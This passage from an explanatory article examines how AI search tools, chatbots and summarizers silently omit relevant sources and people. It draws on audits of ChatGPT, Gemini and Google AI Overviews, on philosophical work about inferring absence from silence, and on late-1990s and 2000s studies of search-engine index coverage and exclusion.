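# Silent omission of sources and people by AI search and summaries

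## How a source or person drops out of an AI answer

Chatbots, AI search tools and summarizers answer a question with a short text that draws on a small part of what people have written about the subject. All three are AI intermediaries, which stand between a reader and the original sources. A silent omission occurs when an intermediary leaves out a relevant source, person or fact and the answer gives no sign of the gap. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

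Suppose a conference organiser asks a chatbot for the leading experts on a branch of physics and gets eight names. A quick search confirms that all eight exist and work on the subject. Another twenty physicists may belong on the list just as much, but the organiser cannot learn this from the reply. News.at's *Forschende zeigen KI-Bias bei Expertensuche auf* (2026) reports that people do use AI this way to put together panels. It covers an audit by a team at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which found that models tended to suggest older, male, highly cited physicists with strong ties to the United States.

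A commission error is a false or unsupported statement that appears in the answer. Had the chatbot invented a ninth physicist, the organiser could have searched for the name, found nobody and struck it out. The invented name is where the check begins. For a missing physicist there is no such starting point. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make this argument about language models that write answer keys for tests: a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is there in writing, but to find a missing entry the reviewer has to work out the whole key again. In symbols, let S be the complete set of items that belong in the answer and A the set that the answer contains. The commission errors are the items in A but not in S, and every one of them is on the page. The omissions are the items in S but not in A, and none of them is. (The first kind lowers an answer's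 precision and the second its recall.)

A reader who already knows the subject can often notice what an AI answer leaves out. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten scientists and engineers who questioned a small open-weight model connected to their own papers. All ten noticed, without being prompted, that some answers were incomplete. But they worried that a reader who had not studied the papers closely would never know that the system had ignored a section or a whole paper. Some of the incomplete answers contained no mistakes. For example, when asked how a team had characterized its microphones, the system correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration details needed to interpret them.

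People do not always miss omissions more often than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But physicians have a fair idea of what such a message should contain, while the conference organiser asked the chatbot because she did not know which names to expect.

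### The places where an item can be lost

An AI system can produce a name or a fact from memory, using the patterns that training left in the model, or it can look up documents when it receives a question, which is called retrieval. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) divides the work of an AI search engine into retrieving pages, extracting their text and writing the response. Dividing the work into smaller steps shows more places where a source or person can drop out.

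A person can first drop out during training, because a model learns little or nothing about someone who rarely appears in the text its developer collected. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "long-tail knowledge" for rare entities, niche expertise and languages with little digital text, and notes that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts than common ones.

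Even when a fact is in the training data, a model may fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the fact and having it supply the rest, and they tested recall by asking questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Models stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

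Calderon and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy depends on the direction of the question. A model may correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club, even though it can pick the right band from a list. Requests for experts on a subject probably often take this harder form, because biographies usually name the person before the field. If so, a chatbot could confirm a physicist's expertise when asked about her by name and still omit her from a list of experts. The test covered only facts from Wikipedia, and scholars without an article there presumably fare worse.

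Retrieval can supply sources that a model learned little about in training, but only if the system can read their pages. Site owners can use a "noindex" instruction to keep a page out of a search engine's index, or "nosnippet" to stop the engine from showing extracts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and warn that publishers who used these controls may be missing from the sources they counted. Fewer than 1 percent of the pages they gathered had a paywall. This is consistent with paywalls keeping pages out but does not prove it, because the study did not count the relevant paywalled pages that Google could have cited. Layout can also cause problems when a system has full access, because automatic tools sometimes merge the columns of a scholarly paper or lose its equations.

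The next loss occurs when the system rewrites the user's question as search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service in the United States to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches that followed. ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword queries, which kept 43 percent of the question's words. It added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28 percent of its queries. When they ran the same question twice on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7 percent and its cited pages by 15 percent. A page that fits the question well can therefore match none of the queries in one run and several in the next.

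What the model learned in training also affects this step. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67 percent of cases when the model would have recommended that brand without search, and in 11 percent when it would not have. An item with little presence in the training data can therefore be missed in retrieval as well.

Ranking then removes most of what the search finds. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages it ranked first, 12.2 percent of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5 percent of those at ranks 11 to 20.

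A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The system in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* stopped at 60 sentences to stay within a limit of about 8,000 tokens, however much the papers contained. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search context size" setting at OpenAI and Perplexity that controls how much web content reaches the model. A scholar named only in the text the system cuts drops out of the answer, even though the search found the right page.

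Text that reaches the model may still have no effect on the answer. Chen and Koudas gave the models the same eight sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60 percent of answers when the source came first and in 43 percent when it came last. Gemini's model cited a source in 57 to 59 percent of answers regardless of its position, so the effect of order depends on the model.

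An answer can also use a fact from a source without naming the source or its author. Strauss and colleagues looked for this in 13,929 answers from spring 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three to four. They treated every page in a system's log as relevant and read, so the gap between visits and citations includes both pages that shaped the answer without credit and pages the model didn't use. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separately measures how often a platform cites a page and how much the page appears to influence the text.

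Lastly, an operator's rule can remove an item that got through everything else, as when a filter stops a chatbot from printing a certain name. Some rules appear to withhold the whole AI answer. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries that Google answered with AI rose from 1 percent to 66 percent. They infer that Google changed its policy, but a change in the technology could have contributed, and users had no way to tell.

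### Two ways in for a name, one for a page

These losses affect pages and people unequally. All 22,315 page citations that Chen and Koudas checked in ChatGPT's answers on home internet came from its own searches, so a page that those searches miss has no other way to be cited. A name can also come from the model's memory. In 46 percent of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

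The second way into an answer mostly helps those who are already well known. Chen and Koudas repeated the study with 55 questions about a niche kind of business software. Without search, ChatGPT's model named the small vendors they tracked for only 2 to 16 percent of the questions, compared with 61 to 72 percent for the large internet providers. When the answer cited an outside page that named a small vendor, the odds that the answer also named the vendor were about 40 times higher, but only about 4 times higher for the large providers. An obscure name is therefore usually left out when the search misses it, though a famous one may still appear. Chen and Koudas studied brands, using small models, so their figures should not be applied to scholars, but the mechanism does not seem limited to commerce.

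### What a list of links shares with an AI answer

Search engines left things out long before they wrote answers, and several of the same losses affect an ordinary page of results.

| Where the item is lost | Ranked list of links | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or rare in training data | No: the list comes from an index of pages | Yes |
| Blocked, paywalled or unindexed | Yes | Yes |
| Not matched by the queries | Yes, but the reader can reword the query | Yes, and the system writes the queries |
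| Ranked too low | Yes, but the reader can scroll on | Yes, usually out of the reader's sight |
| Cut to fit the model's input | No | Yes |
| Read but not used | No | Yes |
| Used but not cited | No | Yes |
| Removed by a rule | Yes | Yes |

The new losses all come from putting a language model between the documents and the reader. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the older systems as filters that ranked existing documents and left people to inspect and judge several of them. A generated answer merges the documents into one text. Aral and colleagues call this a move from navigation to synthesis.

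The old losses also become harder to notice. Readers of a results page can see that more results follow on the next page, but a paragraph with eight names in it gives no sign that others were left out. Readers who scroll down from an AI Overview to the ordinary results see a second selection, rather than the list from which Google made the first. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the domains cited in overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query.

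### How moderate losses multiply

An example with invented numbers shows the combined effect. Take 200 pages that are all relevant to a question, and suppose that:

- 0.9 of them are open to the system,
- 0.5 of the open pages match its queries,
- 0.6 of the matching pages rank high enough to reach the model,
- 0.5 of those contribute to the answer, and
- 0.7 of the contributing pages get a citation.

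The number of pages falls from 200 to 180, 90, 54, 27 and finally about 19. The share that survives is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0945,

or about 9 percent, although no single stage removed more than half of what reached it. The multiplication does not require the stages to be independent, because each figure is a share of the pages that survived the stage before.

Small disadvantages multiply in the same way. If pages by little-known authors are one tenth less likely to pass each stage (0.81 instead of 0.9, for example), about 5.6 percent of them are cited, a rate two fifths lower than for other pages. An auditor who examined any one stage would find only a slight difference.

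The invented numbers may overstate how many pages get through. In that example, 21 percent of the pages that the search finds pass the last three stages, while ChatGPT in the study by Chen and Koudas cited 3 of 26, or about 12 percent. However, some of those 26 pages were no doubt irrelevant and should have been left out.

### Selection and omission

Every summary leaves something out, so a low survival rate is not in itself a fault. Some requests ask only for a selection. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who asks for the best real estate agent in Warsaw and expects one name from all the agents who could do the job. The claim that a particular source or person was wrongly left out therefore needs an argument.

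In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) count an absence as bias only if the missing perspective would have been "substantively relevant". To set a standard of relevance from outside the models, they asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect a religious element in answers to everyday questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty. From a pool of 343 questions, they kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between these expectations and the models' answers. All 27 models they tested mentioned religion less than people expected, but this is partly because they chose the questions for that mismatch. Their standard is also open to dispute, since what Americans expect need not settle what a good answer contains, and they acknowledge that developers may fear seeming to proselytize. Still, the procedure avoids treating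 every omission as harmful.

Because the conference organiser asked for leading experts, leaving out a physicist with a much weaker record is selection, but leaving out one whose record equals those of the eight listed is an omission. The omission does harm if that physicist misses an invitation or the conference ends up with a weaker panel as a result. If the chatbot had said that these were eight of perhaps thirty suitable people, the same physicists would be missing, but the organiser would know to keep looking.

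How much an exclusion matters can depend on the purpose of the question. Chen and Koudas found that, at equal rank, ChatGPT was more likely to cite a brand's own pages and much less likely to cite comparison pages and Reddit threads. Someone looking for a provider's current prices loses little by this, but someone who wants to know whether customers are satisfied may lose the most useful pages.

The basis for the system's choice also matters. AI tools for finding literature score candidate papers and highlight a few, and *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that researchers who rely on them assume the scores reflect a paper's content and not its author's prestige. Chen and Koudas tested a similar assumption for products. They gave ChatGPT's model factual profiles of five products and had it pick a top three, stating in the prompt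 that the brand names were assigned at random and carried no information. The same profile reached the top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and in 39 percent under another. The facts were identical, so they cannot justify the difference. Outside an experiment, two scholars or two papers are never identical, so a critic who calls an absence unjustified has to show that the missing one was at least as relevant as those the answer included.

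## What a reader can infer from silence

A conference organiser who gets eight names from a chatbot may infer that a ninth physicist is not a leading expert, because the chatbot would otherwise have named her. People constantly reason this way and are often right. For example, they assume that no world war has begun because they would have heard about it. The inference depends on coverage, the chance that an intermediary would have reported something if it were true and relevant. If the organiser misjudges the chatbot's coverage, she can reach a false conclusion even when every sentence in the reply is true.

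### Goldberg's conditions

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this inference in his book *Relying on Others* (2010). It rests on the conditional "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Someone who has heard nothing, and who is right about the conditional, can infer that the thing is not true. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, quotes five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for knowledge of this kind. In plainer words, they are:

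1. **Source existence.** Some group in the person's community is disposed to report on such matters.
2. **Reliable coverage.** The group reliably uncovers truths in that area and makes them public.
3. **Sufficient interval.** The group has had enough time to make the discovery and report it.
4. **Silence.** The person has in fact met no such report.
5. **Receptivity.** The person would come across a report if the group made one.

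In one of Palermos's examples, a listener has had the radio on for twenty minutes, hears nothing about a protest in the city centre and concludes that there is none. This is reasonable if the station follows local events and would announce a protest within twenty minutes. If the protest began two minutes ago, the station has not had enough time to report it. If the listener has been in the shower and could not hear the radio, receptivity fails, and the listener can infer nothing from the silence even though the station reports local events promptly.

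In an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a case in which the second condition fails. He told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it if it were true. But the fall in poverty had received relatively little news coverage. Goldberg warns that people who reason this way tend to keep their existing beliefs about subjects their news sources neglect, such as conditions in the local prison.

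The mistake can also lead a reader to reject evidence that would correct it. Goldberg imagines a devotee of Fox News who dismisses reliable reports on climate change because he hasn't met them on Fox. *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people lack exposure to relevant information, from echo chambers, where they have learned to distrust everyone outside. The devotee may be in a bubble without being in an echo chamber. One outside report should be enough to burst a bubble, since it supplies the missing information, but a person who trusts the bubble's coverage has a reason to reject that report. Similarly, if a colleague recommends the ninth physicist, the organiser may dismiss the recommendation on the grounds that the chatbot would have listed her.

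### When absence of evidence counts as evidence

Logic textbooks warn against the argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, explains that such arguments usually fail because a claim can be false without anyone being able to find out. They succeed when the person would have known if the claim were false, and a person who knows this independently can gain knowledge from silence. The organiser therefore has to learn about an AI tool's coverage from somewhere other than its answer, because eight correct names are no evidence that the tool would have named a ninth.

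Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, turn the idea into a formal principle. They merge Goldberg's first three conditions into a single coverage condition. Let E(p) mean that a person has evidence for a statement p because she relies on a particular source. With good coverage, the following holds for a high proportion of statements:

E(p) if and only if p.

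Suppose that coverage is good for both p and not-p, so that a person would have evidence justifying belief in whichever is true. If she has no such evidence for p, then p is false, so not-p is true and she has evidence that justifies believing not-p. In such cases, her lack of evidence for p amounts to evidence for not-p, contrary to the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

The principle sets two conditions for a source. The first is that p is true whenever the person has evidence for it, which rules out errors of commission. The second is that she has evidence for p whenever p is true, which rules out omissions. A reader needs only the second condition to infer from a source's silence that p is false.

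Evidence must also spread beyond the source that first finds it, a requirement that Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss and the philosopher Axel Gelfert calls "epistemic penetration." Their example is a news agency that relies on reporters in the field and supplies national agencies. If any link in such a chain breaks, the reader hears nothing, just as if nothing had happened. An AI intermediary adds several links, from the search index to the final choice of citations.

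Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, draws on Douglas Walton's account, on which the norms of a dialogue determine when participants may close an argument. She treats Goldberg's coverage as the limiting case, because a person uses it to dismiss a surprising claim with hardly any exchange. On this view, the organiser who stops at eight names has closed the discussion early. Unlike a printed newspaper, a chatbot lets her reopen it by asking "Who else?" If four more suitable names appear, she knows that silence in the first reply was a poor guide.

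She could also ask the chatbot to object to her list. Heinzelmann and Hartmann (2022) argue in *Deliberation and confidence change* that, under certain circumstances, a person who endorses a claim may become more confident in it when she expects serious objections from someone else and hears none. The expectation is essential, because if a chatbot rarely objected to anything, she could infer almost nothing from its failure to object to her list.

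Some arguments from ignorance may be sound without coverage. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents cases that seem cogent even though the truth might not have come to light. The presumption of innocence is a possible example, since a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, whether or not an investigation would have uncovered it. Similarly, an organiser with eight places to fill can stop looking when she has eight good speakers. She makes a mistake only if she also concludes that the people she didn't invite are less qualified.

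### The same silence at two levels of coverage

Suppose that, before asking, the organiser gives the ninth physicist a 0.5 chance of being qualified. Suppose too that the tool never names an unqualified person, and let c be its coverage, the share of qualified people whom it names. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is qualified after the tool has failed to name her is

0.5 × (1 − c) / [0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.5] = (1 − c) / (2 − c).

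If the tool names 90 percent of the qualified physicists, the chance that an omitted physicist is qualified is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. If it names 35 percent, the chance is 0.65 / 1.65, or about 39 percent. An organiser who assumes the tool names 90 percent when it names 35 percent will all but rule out someone with about a two in five chance of being qualified, even though her arithmetic is correct and the tool's answer contains no false sentence.

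The calculation is simpler in odds. Silence reduces the odds that someone is qualified to 1 − c times their starting value, where c is coverage. Even odds therefore become 0.1 to 1 at 90 percent coverage and 0.65 to 1 at 35 percent. Other evidence changes the starting odds. If recommendations from two trusted colleagues had made the organiser 90 percent confident that the physicist was qualified, silence would lower that confidence to 47 percent under high coverage but only to 85 percent under low coverage.

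Commission errors weaken the inference further. If the tool also names a share f of unqualified people, silence multiplies the odds that a person is qualified by (1 − c) / (1 − f). If the tool names qualified and unqualified people at the same rate (c = f), the factor is 1 and silence gives the reader no information. This could happen if the tool chose names by fame in a field where fame is unrelated to the qualification.

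Coverage is hard to estimate because it can differ between groups of people. Suppose the organiser tests the tool with ten physicists she already knows to be qualified, and it names nine. She infers 90 percent coverage. But the physicists she knows are probably better known than those she doesn't, and the tool may name only 35 percent of the others. Her estimate is correct only for the physicists she already knew, who are the ones she least needed help finding.

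### Goldberg's conditions and a changing answer

Goldberg offers his five conditions as sufficient, so an inference that fails one may still be reasonable. Pedersen and Kallestrup treat their combined coverage condition as necessary. On their version, a reader who lacks coverage cannot draw a good conclusion from silence, even if the conclusion happens to be true.

Goldberg wrote about people who investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup describe the condition as tracking whether something is true and making evidence available, so that it also fits sources without intentions, such as eyesight. Under that description, a chatbot can count as a source. However, a newspaper with a science desk follows physics whether or not a particular reader asks about it, while a chatbot usually assembles its answer when asked. Journals and universities do the following of physics that the chatbot's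 answer depends on.

How reliable coverage is depends heavily on the subject. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, uses Goldberg's conditional to argue that laypeople can trust experts without watching them answer every objection, because a good objection would already have received a proper answer. The argument assumes that experts would address an objection worth addressing, that they would change their minds if it were strong enough, and that the public would hear of the change. Levy finds the last assumption plausible only for the broad outlines of subjects that matter to public policy. If a video put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4, a viewer could not dismiss the new range on the grounds that the news would have reported such a revision. The same is true of a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini.

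An AI intermediary affects only the last of Levy's three claims. Experts may handle objections well, but the summary may still leave out the result. The loss is probably small for major facts, since a system that misses one page about them will find another. But people also ask AI tools about narrow specialties, where the relevant knowledge may come from a single paper or person and where, according to Levy, coverage was already weak.

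The sufficient interval is harder to judge with a chatbot than with a newspaper. Someone who reads a daily newspaper for a month has about thirty chances to see a story reported, and each day without it adds a little evidence against it. A chatbot's answer provides only one chance. If the model relies on memory alone, it can't report anything that happened after its training data ends, however long the reader waits before asking. With retrieval, it can include recent material, but only if the index does. The "by now" in Goldberg's conditional therefore refers to a date that the reader often doesn't know.

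The silence condition is less trivial than it looks, because the organiser can see only that the physicist's name is missing from one run. If names vary between runs as much as the pages that Chen and Koudas saw ChatGPT cite, another organiser with the same question might get a list that includes the physicist but leaves out one of the original eight.

Asking again helps only if chance caused the omission. Suppose that each run names any given qualified person with a probability of 0.35, independently of the other runs. The chance that five runs all miss that person is 0.65⁵, or about 0.12, so five silent runs lower an initial 50 percent chance that someone is qualified to about 10 percent. Suppose instead that the tool always finds the same 35 percent of qualified people and never finds the rest. The chance is then 39 percent after five silent runs, the same as after one. Real systems presumably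 combine the two patterns. New names in later runs prove that the first list was incomplete, but if the list doesn't change, the tool may have found everyone or may be missing the same people each time.

The organiser reads the whole reply, but receptivity also depends on how she asked, because a model may recognise a name that it leaves out of a list. A reader who suspects an omission can check by asking the system about the name directly, but this doesn't help someone who has never heard the name.

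AI tools rarely state the coverage of their answers, and philosophers disagree about what makes a reader's inference from an omission reliable. Goldberg holds that two people with the same mental states can differ in the reliability of their beliefs because one lives in a community with better coverage. By analogy, two organisers could read identical lists from different tools and reason in the same way, but only one of them would be reasoning reliably. Palermos objects that reliability depends on whether each person has adjusted her expectations to the coverage she has. He also argues that the conditional is either true or false, so a belief based on it cannot be more or less reliable. That is hard to apply to a list of experts, where coverage of 35, 60 or 90 percent supports different degrees of confidence.

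Levy accepts that people can wrongly believe they have coverage and may never experience anything that reveals the mistake. Some Facebook users made this mistake when they blamed friends for the absence of posts that the site's algorithm had hidden. Goldberg and Palermos disagree about what makes a belief in coverage reliable, but on either view a reader needs some outside information about how much the tool leaves out to set her expectations correctly.

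### Newspapers, libraries and known scope

A fair objection is that readers never had good coverage. Goldberg's own examples of failure come from ordinary news. He notes that newspapers did not keep readers fully informed of the known health risks of Covid-19 early in the pandemic, and that many people still expect the local coverage they had before so many local outlets closed. His friend was wrong about world poverty without using a chatbot, and might well have learned the truth by asking one directly whether extreme poverty had fallen.

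One reply is that readers could often find out what older sources covered. A library catalogue lists what the library holds, and a bibliography usually states the years and languages it covers. A scholar missing from a directory of living physicists may have died before it appeared. Readers can check a source's scope and give less weight to omissions that it explains. Newspapers are less explicit about their scope, but their sections and habits stay fairly stable, so a regular reader can notice that a paper seldom writes about prisons.

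Readers could also draw on several outlets. Suppose three newspapers each have a 60 percent chance of reporting a certain kind of event. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an event happened, silence from one newspaper lowers that to about 29 percent. Silence from all three lowers it to about 6 percent if their failures are independent, so several mediocre newspapers can together provide good coverage. A person who replaces all three with one AI answer may lose that benefit, even if the tool is better than any single newspaper.

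Neither point settles the comparison. Newspapers that depend on the same agency share its gaps, and many readers bought only one paper. Readers can also consult several chatbots, though systems trained on much the same text and searching the same web probably miss many of the same people. And a known scope helps only readers who look it up, which Goldberg's friend had not done. Still, a careful reader of the older sources could correct for their omissions, while the user of an AI answer often lacks the information to do so.

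Software could supply some of that information. The SEC, the US securities regulator, answered a May 2018 records request about consumer complaints and investigations. For complaints, it named the systems that staff had searched, said they had found nothing, and invited further details that might prompt another search. For investigations, it would "neither confirm nor deny" that records exist. The first reply is some evidence that there were no complaints, but the second is no evidence either way about investigations. If an AI summary left out both subjects, the reader couldn't tell these two cases apart.

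Even a rough statement of scope would change what the organiser can conclude. If the chatbot told her that its eight names came from about thirty equally suitable physicists, she could put its coverage at 27 percent. Its silence about the ninth would then lower her estimate only from 50 to 42 percent.

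## Earlier studies of exclusion by search engines and social feeds

A 1997 book about AltaVista, then one of the largest search engines, told readers that if they couldn't find something with it, "it's probably not out there". Whether this was good advice depended on how much of the web was in AltaVista's index, the pages it had copied and could search. Nobody could look this up, because no complete list of web pages existed. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton got around the problem by comparing engines with each other, as they explain in *Searching the Web* (1999).

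### Estimating a total that nobody can see

An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Engine A has 100 million pages in its index. A tester sends the same queries to engines A and B. B returns 1,000 pages, and A returns 300 of the same pages. If B's pages are a fair sample of the web, A has indexed about 300 / 1,000 = 30 percent of it, and the whole web contains about

100 million / 0.3 ≈ 333 million pages.

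Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

In December 1997, Lawrence and Giles ran 575 queries from their institute's staff on six search engines. They counted a page only if they could download it and it contained the search terms. From the overlap between the two largest engines, they estimated that the web had at least 320 million indexable pages. HotBot had indexed 34 percent of these, AltaVista 28 percent and Lycos 3 percent. The six engines together returned about 3.5 times as many pages as one engine.

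The estimate is a lower bound because all the engines were more likely to index popular pages with many links, so their indexes overlapped more than independent samples would. Suppose the web has 200 popular pages and 800 obscure ones, and each engine indexes 90 percent of the popular pages and 15 percent of the obscure ones. Each engine then has 180 + 120 = 300 pages, or 30 percent of the web. If the engines index pages independently within each group, any two share about 162 popular pages and 18 obscure ones, 180 in all. The formula therefore estimates that each engine covers 180 / 300 = 60 percent of the web and that the web has 500 pages, half the true number.

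*Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) reports that the statisticians Dobra and Fienberg later revised the estimate of 320 million to about 788 million. If the revised figure is right, HotBot's share would fall from 34 percent to about 14 percent.

The queries were another possible source of error, since scientists search for unusual things. Bharat and Broder (1998), in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines*, used random combinations of words as queries. They picked a page at random from one engine's top 100 results, then searched for it in another engine using its most distinctive words. This method has its own biases, and the Stanford NLP Group's *Index size and estimation* lists several, including one towards long documents. Bharat and Broder found that in November 1997 about 2.2 million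 pages were in the indexes of all four engines they studied, less than 1.4 percent of the pages the engines held between them.

The engines had very different indexes, but the overlap was still about four times as large as it would have been if they had selected pages independently. Bharat and Broder estimated the four indexes at roughly 77, 100, 32 and 17 million pages and the web at over 200 million. Four independent selections of those sizes from 200 million pages would have only about half a million pages in common.

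The best-known figure from this period comes from a second study by Lawrence and Giles, published in *Nature* in July 1999, which found that no engine had indexed more than about 16 percent of the web. As the journalist Rachel Chalmers described the new method at the time, Lawrence and Giles tried random IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, instead of using overlap. They estimated from the replies that 2.8 million servers held public web pages. A sample of 2,500 servers had an average of 289 pages each, which implies a total of about 800 million pages (2.8 million × 289). Northern Light, the largest engine, reported an index of 128 million pages, or 16 percent of that total. Google had 7.8 percent, and all eleven engines together had about 42 percent.

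These percentages depend on which pages are counted in the total. In *Counting Angels on a Pinhead*, Dahn (2000) complained that newspapers had reported the 800 million figure as the size of the public web. The figure left out pages behind search forms and free registration, as well as most PDF files, although anyone could read them. Including them would have lowered every engine's share. Dahn also pointed out that 9.8 percent of Northern Light's links were dead, which lowers its share of the existing web from 16 to 14.4 percent.

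A single measurement can also go out of date quickly. Van den Bosch and colleagues estimated the size of Google's and Bing's indexes for almost nine years and found that the estimates varied widely, largely because the companies changed how they indexed and ranked pages.

The share of the web that an engine indexes also differs from coverage in the sense used earlier. A page outside the index cannot appear in the results, but a page inside it may rank so low that nobody sees it. However, because engines favoured popular pages, someone with a common question was probably better served than one would expect from the 16 percent figure.

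### Which countries' sites were missing

Vaughan and Thelwall (2004), in *Search Engine Coverage Bias*, tested whether search engines favoured sites from the United States, whereas an engine that had indexed a random 16 percent of the web would have treated every site owner alike. A sample drawn from a search engine would have contained only sites the engine had already indexed, so their program generated random web addresses with names of up to four letters and tried each one. When an address led to a site, their crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, counted the site's pages. They then checked how many of those pages three search engines had indexed.

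Vaughan and Thelwall removed personal, unfinished and password-protected sites, which left 521 commercial sites (143 each from the United States and China, 141 from Taiwan and 94 from Singapore). The table shows the percentage of sites from which each engine had indexed at least one page.

| Engine | United States | China | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87 | 70 | 56 | 75 |
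| AllTheWeb | 83 | 61 | 50 | 75 |
| AltaVista | 80 | 52 | 41 | 4 |

The gap was wider for individual pages. Across the three engines, the median American site had 89 percent of its pages indexed, compared with 22 percent for China, 3 percent for Taiwan and none for Singapore. A business in Singapore could therefore allow every crawler to visit its site and still be missing from most searches.

The Singapore sites were in English, like the American ones, yet on the whole the engines indexed them less fully than the Chinese-language sites, so language did not explain the difference. The number of links from other sites explained it better, correlating with the share of a site's pages in the index at 0.6 for AllTheWeb and 0.47 for AltaVista. Crawlers find new sites by following links from sites they already know, and sites tend to link to others in their own country. American sites had started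 earlier, so a new American site was more likely to receive a link from a page the engines had already visited. Vaughan and Thelwall call this a success-breeds-success effect and conclude that the bias was not deliberate, although they did not investigate political or social causes.

To support this explanation, they divided each site's indexed share by its number of incoming links and found that the American advantage disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a site's indexed share can hardly exceed 100 percent, while its links can run into the thousands. The division therefore gives heavily linked sites a low score even when an engine has indexed them completely. The correlation is better evidence, but it leaves room for other causes, such as the age of a site.

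Short addresses were also an imperfect sample, since the earliest sites probably took many of them. But the sampling alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, and all three engines ranked the United States first.

### The case for disclosure and oversight

In *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argue that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, in some cases by design and in others by accident. They regard this as a political problem as well as a technical one. The web had won wide support partly because it promised to give many people a voice, and biased engines would narrow what it could do for society.

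The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* summarises how they thought sites were lost. Yahoo! then relied on human editors, who by one estimate accepted about a quarter of the pages that people submitted. Their criteria were vague, and they lowered the bar when a category needed more entries. Other engines used crawlers, which favoured pages with many links from sites that were themselves well linked. A page that got into the index then had to compete for one of the ten places on the first page of results. Each of these steps helped sites that were already popular or rich. (Deliberate exclusion also includes cases in which the law requires an engine to remove a page.)

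Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would stop search engines from excluding sites. They expected most searchers to click on the first useful result and stop. A market can correct a bad product if customers notice the flaw and can switch, but these searchers wouldn't notice that the engine had left out a better page. The page's owner would have reason to complain but isn't the engine's customer. Introna and Nissenbaum also expected an engine competing for a mass audience to serve mass tastes, at the expense of small and unusual sites.

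They therefore proposed that search engines disclose exactly how they index and rank pages, and that the public have some oversight of the engines. Disclosure would help site owners understand why nobody could find their sites, and it would warn searchers about the biases in their results.

### Granka's reply

In *The Politics of Search*, Granka (2010) answered these arguments ten years later. The article lists her affiliations as Stanford's communication department and user experience research at Google, and Google's research site includes it among the company's publications. She therefore knew search from the inside, but her employer had a strong interest in her conclusion. She cites Matt Cutts and Udi Manber, who both worked at Google, for the claim that disclosure would increase spam. This means some of her evidence comes from the company that would have had to do the disclosing, though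 it doesn't make her argument wrong.

She begins by accepting that somebody has to select, because a query may match millions of pages and no one can read them all. Unlike newspaper editors, who choose stories case by case, a search engine applies the same rules to every page.

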